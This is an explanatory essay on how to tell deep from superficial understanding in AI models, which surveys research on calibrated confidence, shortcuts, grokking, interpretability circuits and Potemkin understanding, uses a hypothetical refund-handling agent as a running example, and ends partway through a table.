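A model's stated confidence can also fail to match its own internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to close this gap. They estimate internal confidence from agreement between samples, so a model that gives the same date in six of ten attempts should state 60%, whether or not the date is right. The training works as follows:

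1. The model writes several answers to a question, with a confidence number for each sentence.
2. A program compares each number with how consistently the model's samples support the sentence. F is the share of sentences where the two are close.
3. The model predicts F for its own answer.
4. The program scores the prediction as Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)².
5. If an answer's confidence numbers match better than the group's average, the program multiplies that advantage by 1 + Z, so that training reinforces the answer more strongly.

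If the advantage is 0.2, a perfect prediction raises it to 0.4, and a prediction that is off by 0.5 raises it to 0.35. The reward for self-knowledge is therefore a fairly small adjustment, and some of the benefit may come from giving good matches more weight.

The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten. A score of 1 means that stated and internal confidence match perfectly:

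| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, training dataset | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of all ten | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B, training dataset | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B, average of all ten | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning helped Qwen on the kind of question it was trained on but left it slightly worse overall. With the feedback, nearly all of the gain carried over to other kinds of question, even mathematics. Training on any of three other datasets gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81. Without this training, but with a prompt designed to help them, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. Accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen.

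However, this score measures whether a model reports its confidence faithfully, and that confidence may be misplaced. If the billing agent assumes the current exchange rate in all ten of ten attempts, a faithful report is 100%, even if the assumption is wrong. Llama's internal confidence was a worse guide to accuracy after training with the feedback (Brier score 0.26) than after ordinary reinforcement learning (0.20). Qwen's was a better guide after training with the feedback (0.19 against 0.26).

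All three training methods used models with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks that take a single answer. Kaddour and colleagues suggest training models to judge whole agent runs, but each training example would need a long run with a known outcome. Software tests can supply some of these outcomes. For other work, developers would need either people to judge the results, which is expensive, or substitute measures that may not reflect real success.

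## What separates deep from superficial understanding

The billing agent might answer a thousand ordinary questions about refunds, state 95% confidence each time and get 95% of them right. It would be perfectly calibrated, but only for questions like those. If the next customer returns half of a taxed order paid for in yen, the agent's record is little help in predicting whether it will get the refund right. The result depends on whether its earlier answers came from understanding how price, tax and exchange rate fit together or from a large stock of typical cases.

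*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review from Princeton and elsewhere, illustrates the difference between deep and superficial understanding with two imaginary systems that predict how far (d) an object falls in a given time (t). LOOK-UP uses a table of measured distances, while EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the measurements include the effect of air resistance and the formula ignores it.

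If the table has entries for two seconds and three seconds but nothing in between, LOOK-UP can't give the distance an object falls in two and a half seconds. EQUATION gives about 31 metres, or about 5 metres with the Moon's value of g. LOOK-UP would still rank first on a benchmark made up of the table's entries.

### What understanding might require

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that most philosophers who study understanding start from the idea that it means grasping connections. Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. On this view, an agent could store the tax rate, the exchange-rate rule and the returns policy as separate facts without understanding refunds. It would also have to represent that the refunded tax depends on the refunded price, and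 that both depend on the exchange rate from the day of purchase.

Catherine Elgin also thinks understanding means grasping a connected body of information, but she denies that all of it has to be true. For example, scientists understand gases partly through the model of an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space. Kvanvig requires the information to be at least mostly true. EQUATION shows why this matters for machines. Its formula is false of any object falling through air, but it captures how distance depends on time better than a table of accurate measurements does. In Elgin's view, a false assumption in a system is a defect only if it distorts the answers that matter.

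Alison Hills focuses more on what someone can do. A person who understands why a conclusion holds can explain it in their own words. Given a similar case in which the reasons differ, they can draw the new conclusion and explain that too. The billing agent would have to explain why a yen refund uses the old exchange rate, then work out and justify the refund under a changed accounting rule. This is a demanding standard for a language model because its explanation can differ from the method it used, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it had added two numbers.

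James Woodward's standard is the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. A system that understands refunds should correctly work out what would have changed, and which amounts would have stayed the same, if the tax rate had changed between the purchase and the return or if the customer had used a gift card. It doesn't have to put its reasons into words.

Chen and colleagues divide accounts of understanding into two kinds. In model-based accounts, understanding means having the right internal structure, and good answers are only evidence of it. In ability-based accounts, understanding means performing well across a range of cases, including new ones. EQUATION counts as having deeper understanding than LOOK-UP under both, but an ability-based account can separate them only after someone asks about a time that isn't in the table.

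Understanding can be judged by a system's internal structure or by its abilities, and each kind of evidence helps with a difficulty in the other. An internal structure may have no effect on what the system does. People would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they constantly misapply it, even if a scan found the law encoded in their brain. Abilities have to be inferred from a finite number of tests, so someone must decide how far to generalise beyond them. Knowing how the system produced its answers can justify generalising further. Anyone who wants to predict a system's failures therefore has reason to look for both kinds of evidence.

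Depth also means something different in each family. On a model-based view, Newton's laws give a deeper understanding of planetary motion than Kepler's do, because Kepler's can be derived from them. On an ability-based view, a system understands more deeply if it succeeds across a wider range of conditions.

### The case against machine understanding

Sceptics hold that AI systems don't understand anything. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. The person seems to people outside to understand Chinese, but Searle claims that the person doesn't. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. More recently, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on the form of text cannot learn what the text means.

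Other philosophers think understanding requires more than good performance. Some think it involves conscious experience, such as imagining. Others think it requires the right causal history, so a system can understand strawberries only if something connects it to real ones. The appeal to experience has a weakness even for people, because a person's sense of understanding is not a reliable guide to whether they understand, as Chen and colleagues note.

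A common answer to Searle is that the person in the room is only one component, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes a different approach. He proposes a deliberately thin notion that says nothing about consciousness and comes in degrees. A system understands some property of a target, such as the right refund for an order, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

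- Part of the system works as an adequate model of the target.
- That part tracks the property without having memorised it.
- Stable rules connect the model's inputs and outputs to the target. Freeborn calls these bridge principles.
- The system itself can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn uses description length to define memorising. If L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data D, and H is a hypothesis about it, then H has captured a pattern only if

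L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D | H) is what remains to be said about the data once H is given. A look-up table saves nothing, because it grows with every new case. Saving space isn't enough, however, since a rule can also compress accidental features of the data. Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness: changes that shouldn't matter must leave the prediction about the same. The billing agent's refund should not depend on the customer's name or the order in which the items are listed. An agent that refunded $40 to everyone would pass this test too, so it can expose memorising but can't establish understanding.

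The main argument for a graded, functional notion of understanding is that it suffices for judging reliability. If two agents had the same internal workings and only one was conscious, they would make the same mistakes, and a company choosing one to handle its refunds would have no practical reason to prefer either. This doesn't refute Searle, who was asking a different question. That question may still matter in AI therapy, where Chen and colleagues think experience and history plausibly play a larger part.

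Researchers can test one strand of scepticism, however. If a model relies on surface regularities in its training data, it should fail where those regularities no longer hold.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. The billing agent might always refund the customer's most recent charge, which is correct for everyone who has placed only one order. This differs from memorisation because the rule also works for new customers with one order. It fails when a customer buys a coat, then a pair of shoes, and returns the coat.

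Robert Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a shortcut in networks trained to name the objects in photographs. They gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant but kept the cat's shape. People still called it a cat, while the networks tended to answer elephant. Texture had been enough to identify most animals in the training photographs, so training did little to make the networks use shape.

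Gary Marcus produced a similar failure with a much simpler task. He trained a small network to return the number it was given, using only even numbers written in binary. The network worked on nearby even numbers it had not seen, but gave nonsensical results for odd ones. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the network could always write 0 as the last digit without making an error in training.

Ordinary tests tend to miss shortcuts because developers usually set aside part of the same data for testing. Held-out photographs therefore contain the same link between texture and animal as the training photographs. Accuracy on the training data is even weaker evidence of understanding. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks able to generalise well from correctly labelled images could also learn random labels perfectly, even though those labels contained no pattern to understand.

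### From memorised sums to a general method

Modular addition gives an unusually clear view of a network moving from memorised answers to a general method. It is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, the sum of 55 and 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, few enough for a network to memorise and for researchers to check completely.

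Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks trained on part of such a table could get all the training sums right, fail on the others for a long time, and then rather suddenly get those right too. They called this grokking, and discovered it when one researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. Freeborn repeated the experiment, training on 60% of the sums, and found the same pattern.

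Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one of these networks had learned, as Beckmann and Queloz describe. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, so that adding two numbers means combining two rotations. It can compute the combined position with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which need only multiplication and addition. In a simplified form, each possible answer c to the sum a + b then gets the score

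score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

and the network gives the answer with the highest score. It never has to subtract 113, because 126 steps round a circle of 113 end at the same place as 13 steps.

The sum runs over several values of k because one circle doesn't separate the right answer clearly enough from the wrong ones. With k = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 1, but its neighbour 14 scores 0.998. On a circle that turns 20 times as fast, 14 would score only 0.44, but 19 would score 0.93. The wrong answers that score well differ from circle to circle, so when the network adds up the scores from five circles, only 13 stands out.

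Nanda and colleagues also disabled parts of the network at various points in its training. Removing the parts that perform the rotations showed how well the network did on memorised answers alone. Removing everything else showed how well the rotations worked by themselves. They identified three phases:

| Phase | Inside the network | Training sums | Other sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Stores individual answers | Nearly all right | Mostly wrong |
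| Circuit formation | The rotation method develops alongside them | Nearly all right | Mostly wrong |
| Cleanup | The stored answers disappear | Nearly all right | Rise to nearly all right |

The networks had learned the general method before it showed in their test results. They switched from memorised answers to this method only when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simple solutions.

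A table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, at just under 7 bits each, while the rule fits on one line. This saving applies to the shortest description of what the network computes and not to the size of the network's file, because the weights take up far more space than either the table or the rule.

Beckmann and Queloz call this principled understanding, because one method now connects facts that used to be separate. It is a good example, in a tiny domain, of what Kvanvig asks for. The network would fail Hills's test, since it can't explain anything, and it couldn't answer many of Woodward's questions. It has no input for the size of the clock, for example, so nobody can ask it what 9 + 5 would be on a clock with 12 positions.

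### Accurate predictions without the map or the law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model can predict well without learning the structure behind its data. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn.

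The researchers then checked whether the proposed turns were consistent with a single street map. Two journeys that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should have the same possible continuations, whatever route each took, while journeys at different intersections should differ in at least one. The models often broke these rules. Chen and colleagues cite the result as a challenge to claims of understanding, because the map implied by the predictions contained impossible street configurations. The models also handled detours badly, though a driver with a correct map could manage them.

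In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict a planet's path accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law determines this force from the masses and the distance between them, so a model that had used the law to predict orbits should have adapted easily. But the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that fitted them best changed with the sample of solar systems. The simpler explanation is that the model had learned rules of thumb that were good enough to predict orbits, though the test is indirect, and the model might have learned the law in a form that the further training couldn't make use of.

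Freeborn's own experiment with orbits shows how much can depend on what the designer supplies. He used a small set of Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars. One system learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It reproduced the recorded positions and the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but nothing in it corresponded to an orbit.

A second system had to describe the orbit as an ellipse and derive the position in the sky from that. It estimated the eccentricity (how far an orbit departs from a circle) at about 0.096 and the period at 687.05 days, compared with modern figures of about 0.093 and 687 days. However, Freeborn had built in the ellipse, the Sun's place at one focus and Kepler's rule for the planet's speed, so the system only had to find the numbers. He accepts that it is debatable how much of the understanding belongs to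 the network. Similarly, if a company's software forced every refund through the correct accounting formula, correct refunds would show little about the agent's understanding of bookkeeping.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn argues that these mixed results are typical. According to his fractured understanding hypothesis, networks often track real regularities, but through many local rules that no small set of principles connects. A small change to a question can cause a different rule to apply, and the answer may then change when it shouldn't. The quantities a network uses internally may also differ from the domain's natural quantities, such as an orbit's eccentricity.

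He gives three reasons to expect this. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, most of which are not unified. Training improves a network in small steps, so it is likely to reach a collection of workable rules before it reaches a general principle. Once the error is low, the network is under little pressure to reorganise. In modular addition, weight decay supplied that pressure, and a simple rule existed. A company's refund policy may have no such rule, because people wrote it one exception at a time.

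One success is better evidence for another when both come from a single principle rather than a patchwork. Freeborn takes this point from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory monstrous if evidence for one of its parts gives no support to the rest. Before grokking, a network's right answer to 55 + 71 is no evidence that it can add 56 and 71. Afterwards, the same method produces both answers. Similarly, fifty correct refunds in dollars are good evidence about refunds in yen only if the agent works both out in the same way. Without knowing whether it does, neither the agent nor anyone else can tell how far its success rate on familiar refunds applies to unfamiliar ones.

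The hypothesis is plausible, but Freeborn's examples support it less than one might expect, because most of them are successes. Besides modular addition and orbits, he discusses a network that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello and one that learned the shape of a ring. Much of the evidence for fragmentation comes from other people's work on shortcuts and arithmetic. He leaves large language models for later, arguing that we would first need to establish whether they understand language and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

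The ring example shows a problem in applying Freeborn's definition, which requires the system itself to derive the property it is supposed to understand. The network learned only numerical values at points in space, and a separate program used them to reconstruct the surface and confirm that it had one hole. Freeborn treats this program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. For an agent with many tools, whether it is judged to understand something could often depend on which tools are counted as part of the agent.

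Human understanding is fragmented too. Freeborn points out that a physicist catches a ball without using Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon. But people can sometimes notice that a situation is unfamiliar and turn to a more general theory, which depends as much on monitoring as on understanding.

### Signs of understanding inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the internal workings of language models can support claims about what the models understand. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence.

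At the first level, called conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The pattern reached its strongest values only for that bridge, so it didn't just stand for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. The pattern can therefore affect what the model writes, but a setting so far outside the normal range is weaker evidence about what the pattern does in ordinary use.

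The second level is understanding the state of the world, which includes tracking changes. The main example is Othello-GPT, the network in Freeborn's example, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves. A move in Othello can flip many discs at once, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which squares. The researchers excluded every game with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data, and the network still proposed legal moves in those games.

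Li and colleagues then trained a probe to read the state of each square from the network's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. That alone would not show that the network used the information. A climate simulation contains jet streams that a suitable program could detect, but few people would say the simulation understands them. Stronger evidence came from changing the activations to represent a different board. The network's proposed moves then fitted the altered board, even when no real game could have led to it.

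Nanda and colleagues later found that the representation was simpler than it had first appeared. Simple probes had failed to identify discs as black or white, but they could distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). The network had organised the board by this distinction, which determines which moves are legal.

The third level is the principled understanding of the modular-addition network, where a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one computation) computes the answers to a whole class of questions. Researchers have also found circuits in much larger models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has one that compares the number of characters written so far with the length of the line, so the model can judge when a line is about to end. This circuit also uses rotations, although nobody designed it to.

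The main objection to treating such a circuit as a sign of understanding is that it may coexist with many local rules. Beckmann and Queloz accept this and regard the mixture as a real difference from human thinking. In the last moves of an Othello game, the network seems to rely less on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are good enough when few squares remain. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models do arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb, each of which helps with some of the sums, rather than by memorising the answers or following a general method.

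A compact circuit therefore shows that a model can solve a problem in a general way, but not that it will do so in a given case. A circuit in the billing agent that correctly handled exchange rates might still be inactive when the request arrived as a scanned receipt. Researchers would have to check that the circuit was active in unusual cases and that disabling it changed the answer. The large models whose circuits this work examines date from 2024 and 2025. Their successors are far more capable, but their better answers could come from more general principles or a larger collection of local rules.

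These circuits also stop developing when training ends. Beckmann and Queloz borrow a distinction from psychology and call the understanding these circuits provide crystallised. Fluid understanding would be the ability to discover a new principle during a task, as the billing agent might have to when it first reads an unusual refund policy. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a system must infer a rule from a few examples, was designed to test this ability. A high score is good evidence that a model can find unfamiliar rules in small coloured grids, but it doesn't show how the model finds them or whether the same method would work on a refund policy.

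## Testing for superficial understanding, from outside and from within

Most people who rely on a model can't examine its circuits, but they can ask it related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. If the billing agent understands the company's refund rule, it should be able to state the rule, apply it to an order, and recognise a refund that breaks it. An agent with superficial understanding may do one of these and fail at the others.

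### Explaining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how often models define a concept correctly but cannot use it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When it then wrote lines for such a poem, they did not rhyme, and it afterwards recognised this.

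The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku, nine came from game theory and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

- **Classify:** decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
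- **Generate:** write an instance that also meets some extra constraints, such as a theme or a required word.
- **Edit:** change an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

A coin toss would get half of the classification questions right. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the error rate on that task, so that 1 means no better than chance. They did not double the other two rates. The table gives the published classification figure and the actual share of errors:

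| Model | Classify, as published | Classify, actual errors | Generate, failures | Edit, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
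| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The results varied a lot by subject. Gemini and Qwen failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude failed none of those on psychological biases. Some of the game theory failures may have come from the tasks' constraints. One task asked for a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose an action with a given probability, and a model could understand what an equilibrium is but still get the algebra wrong.

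### Why a few questions are enough for people

Exams can test a person's understanding with a handful of questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, and asking them to define a haiku will reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues formalise this with interpretations. An interpretation f gives 1 to every use of a concept that it treats as valid and 0 to every other use. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

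if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people held only the 5-7-5 and 5-8-5 interpretations of a haiku. Asking how many syllables the middle line has would then be a keystone question, because only people with the correct interpretation would answer "seven". A model might also answer "seven" but judge poems by whether they mention nature. The question would not detect this error, because no person holds that interpretation. The model's exam score would still predict how well it does on more questions of the same kind, but not how well it uses the concept elsewhere.

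Without keystones, a tester has to sample questions. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding in terms of ability and uses probability theory to work out how many questions to ask. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of this kind, estimating a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 740 randomly chosen questions. *Understanding Understanding* suggests reducing the number by asking for explanations, because a good explanation in effect answers many similar questions that the tester hasn't asked. This works only if the explanation and the other answers come from the same grasp of the subject, and in the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, they often did not.

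### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or several ideas that conflict. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model whether each example was a true instance. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 31%. The average was 11%, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves on no more than 2%. (The published scores are again twice as high.)

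A broader version of this test doesn't need a list of concepts. The model answers a question from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. If the answer is correct, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its answers in separate conversations. It also adds a subtle error to versions of those answers and grades them, because a lenient grader would otherwise look reliable. On average, the grades were wrong or inconsistent 31% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random grading.

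In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but rejected the answer when grading it. Mancoridis and colleagues count such cases as misunderstanding too, since a grader that understood cousins would have accepted the answer. They call the 31% a lower bound because the model may also approve its own wrong answers, which the test doesn't detect. But 31% is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every disagreement reflects misunderstanding, and some may be slips.

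O3-mini contradicted itself on fewer than 2% of its own examples but on 33% of the graded answers. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, notes this pattern in reasoning models and finds no explanation. One possibility is that grading is harder. The model is told to approve an answer only if all of its reasoning is correct, whereas judging an example takes a single yes or no.

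### Objections and newer models

The most serious objection in the LessWrong critique is that the study tested no people. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in a person. Mancoridis and colleagues show errors that they believe no person who understood the concept would make, but these are selected cases. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that met it were only modestly more likely to answer ten more questions correctly. If all ten have to be right, though, even a model with 90% accuracy would succeed only 35% of the time.

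The critique also objects to the material on psychological biases, which consisted of 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists decided by majority vote whether each post showed a given bias. Reasonable people could disagree about many such posts, and the models misclassified about 35% of the posts. But they also misclassified about 21% of the game theory examples, where the right answer is much less open to dispute, so doubtful labels may explain part of the gap but not all of it. The critique's table understates the gap because it halves the generation and editing rates as well as the classification rates.

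All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the leading models of 2026. The closest recent evidence is about how models reason about people. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a person in a story knows with how well they predict or judge what that person does. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper hasn't heard about a product recall but still predict that she will avoid the product.

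On the SimpleToM benchmark, accuracy was 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the applied questions than on the recognition questions. A Llama model got 99.4% of the recognition questions right and 27.5% of the applied ones. On OpenToM the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third benchmark a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. Some models therefore still showed a gap in October 2026, but its size depended heavily on the test. The researchers could close part of the gap by intervening, so that part was not a fixed limit on what the models could do.

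### Changing one part of a problem

Other tests take a problem that models usually solve and change one part of it. What a failure suggests depends on the change:

| Change | What should happen to the answer | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| A premise | It follows the new rule | The model relies on the usual rule |
| Names | It stays the same | The model relies on familiar wording |
| Numbers | It changes by calculation | The model remembers the answer, or calculates badly |
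| An irrelevant fact | It stays the same | The model can't tell which facts matter |
| The format | It stays the same | The skill is tied to one presentation |

**Altered premises.** In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as adding numbers in base 9. In base 9, 27 + 65 is 103, but a model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic answers 92. Accuracy fell substantially, though the models could often still do the task. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the school maths problems of GSM8K but redefines the four arithmetic operations, so that remembering the original answers doesn't help a model. For example, if a + b now means a + b − 2, then 3 + 4 is 5.

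A failure on such a task could also mean that the model lacks necessary knowledge. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* describes a way to check this in a related test with false-premise questions. One question asked for the architect of the Sagrada Família but put the church in the wrong city. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without pointing out the error, the researchers asked it in a new conversation where the church is. They counted the first answer as an oversight only if the model correctly answered Barcelona.

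To test whether models had memorised GSM8K, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of its problems into templates. As *LPDS* (2026) explains, each template fixes the variables, constraints and solution steps but lets names, numbers and other details vary. A program can then generate any number of new problems with known answers. All 25 models tested did worse on the 5,000 new versions than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning.

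That conclusion now looks too strong. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others:

log-odds of a right answer = ease of the original problem + b₁ × variant + b₂ × γ

Here "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem. For a problem containing 12 and 350, γ is 1.08 + 2.54, or about 3.6. Without γ, the new versions had a statistically significant effect in only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. With γ included, the effect was no longer significant in four of those eight models.

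The remaining failures had different likely causes. The drop in the small model phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote code and a computer did the calculation, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. Gemma-2b no longer showed a significant drop when its answers began by listing the given quantities, so it had probably been losing track of which number belonged to what. Długosz and colleagues found only two models whose failures they could not explain except by patterns learned from the training data.

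A non-significant result does not show that there was no drop, because with only 100 original problems the test could easily miss a difference of a few points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, not eight. The original finding therefore probably holds for some models but not for language models in general. All the retested models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

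*INDUCTION* (2026) provides a little evidence on newer models. It asks models to find a logical formula that fits small sets of data, and for 30 problems it replaced the symbols with made-up words such as "Blorp" and "Wump". GPT-5.2 solved 20 of these problems with the original symbols and 22 with the made-up words, while Gemini 3 solved 12 and then 10. Neither model depended much on the familiar symbols, but 30 problems are too few to detect a small effect.

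**Irrelevant additions.** Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that should not affect the answer, which Długosz and colleagues did not retest. For the billing agent, a test designer might add that the coat a customer returned was slightly darker than in the photograph. If the refund changes, the agent may be treating every detail as relevant. The designer has to choose the detail carefully, though, because people normally mention facts for a reason. If the coat were slightly faded, for example, an agent might reasonably ask whether the customer had worn it.

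*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) presents the same logical formulas in six different wordings. The model has to decide whether all the conditions in a formula can be true together. Models can score deceptively well by answering yes too often, so a model that answers yes must also give values that make every condition true. A program then checks those values. This precaution is useful for any test with few possible answers.

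A model that fails in a new format may still have the underlying skill. Llama 3 8B did much worse at school maths when Długosz and colleagues changed the layout of the worked examples in its prompt, and it returned many empty answers. It may have been unable to follow the new layout and solve the problem at the same time.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overrate their own understanding too. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe their procedure:

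1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain, by about half a standard deviation in the data from two of the studies. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in children and in experts. Graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics in their own field, but not how well they could explain everyday devices.

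One proposed cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker, but wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The billing agent could have a similar problem if it knew how to request a refund from the payment provider but not how the provider calculates the tax.

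Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that after trying to explain how a zip works, people also gave lower ratings to their understanding of how snow forms. The usual explanation, that trying to explain a mechanism reveals specific gaps, therefore can't fully account for the lower ratings. Failing to explain one thing seems to make people more modest in general. Ratings may also fall because people give them twice, so two of the three experiments included a group that explained nothing.

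Writing an explanation might also make an agent less confident in general without helping it identify what it didn't understand. Similarly, when GPT-5.2-Codex looked for bugs, it lowered its estimates for both correct and faulty work.

No one seems to have directly repeated Rozenblit and Keil's experiment with language models, which is less surprising given that Liu and colleagues describe research on metacognition in these models as still at an early stage. A good repeat would need one condition in which the model rates its understanding twice without explaining anything, and another in which it explains something unrelated. It would also need questions about the mechanism, to check whether ratings fall most where understanding is worst. Training data probably includes descriptions of the illusion, so a fall in ratings alone might be an imitation of the human result.

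The nearest attempt is *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025). Five models explained concepts from 14 subjects, wrote questions based on the explanations, and then answered the questions without seeing the explanations. Accuracy dropped most in subjects where the models did well on an ordinary benchmark, such as biology and psychology. The models never rated their own understanding, so the study tests for a gap between explaining and answering but not for an illusion of understanding.

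Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro suggest that the method could rank models without an external test. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with benchmark scores, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. The method also scores a model against its own answer key, so a model that gives a false explanation and later repeats the falsehood gets full marks.

### A check that an agent can run on itself

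These tests suggest a procedure an agent could use before it starts work. The billing agent might try it on an order for two jackets at $100 each, plus 10% tax. The customer paid ¥33,000 when a dollar was worth ¥150. She is now returning one jacket, and a dollar is worth ¥160.

**State the principle.** The agent writes down a rule that is precise enough to be wrong:

refund = price of the returned items × (1 + tax rate at purchase) × exchange rate at purchase

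For one jacket, this gives 100 × 1.1 × 150 = ¥16,500. A vague rule such as "refund the correct amount" would fit any result.

**Derive predictions for altered cases.** The agent changes one fact at a time and writes down what the principle implies, before it runs its refund function. Otherwise it might see the function's result first and find a reason to accept it. Suppose the function wrongly uses today's exchange rate:

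| Altered fact | Predicted refund | Function's refund |
|---|---|---|
| None | ¥16,500 | ¥17,600 |
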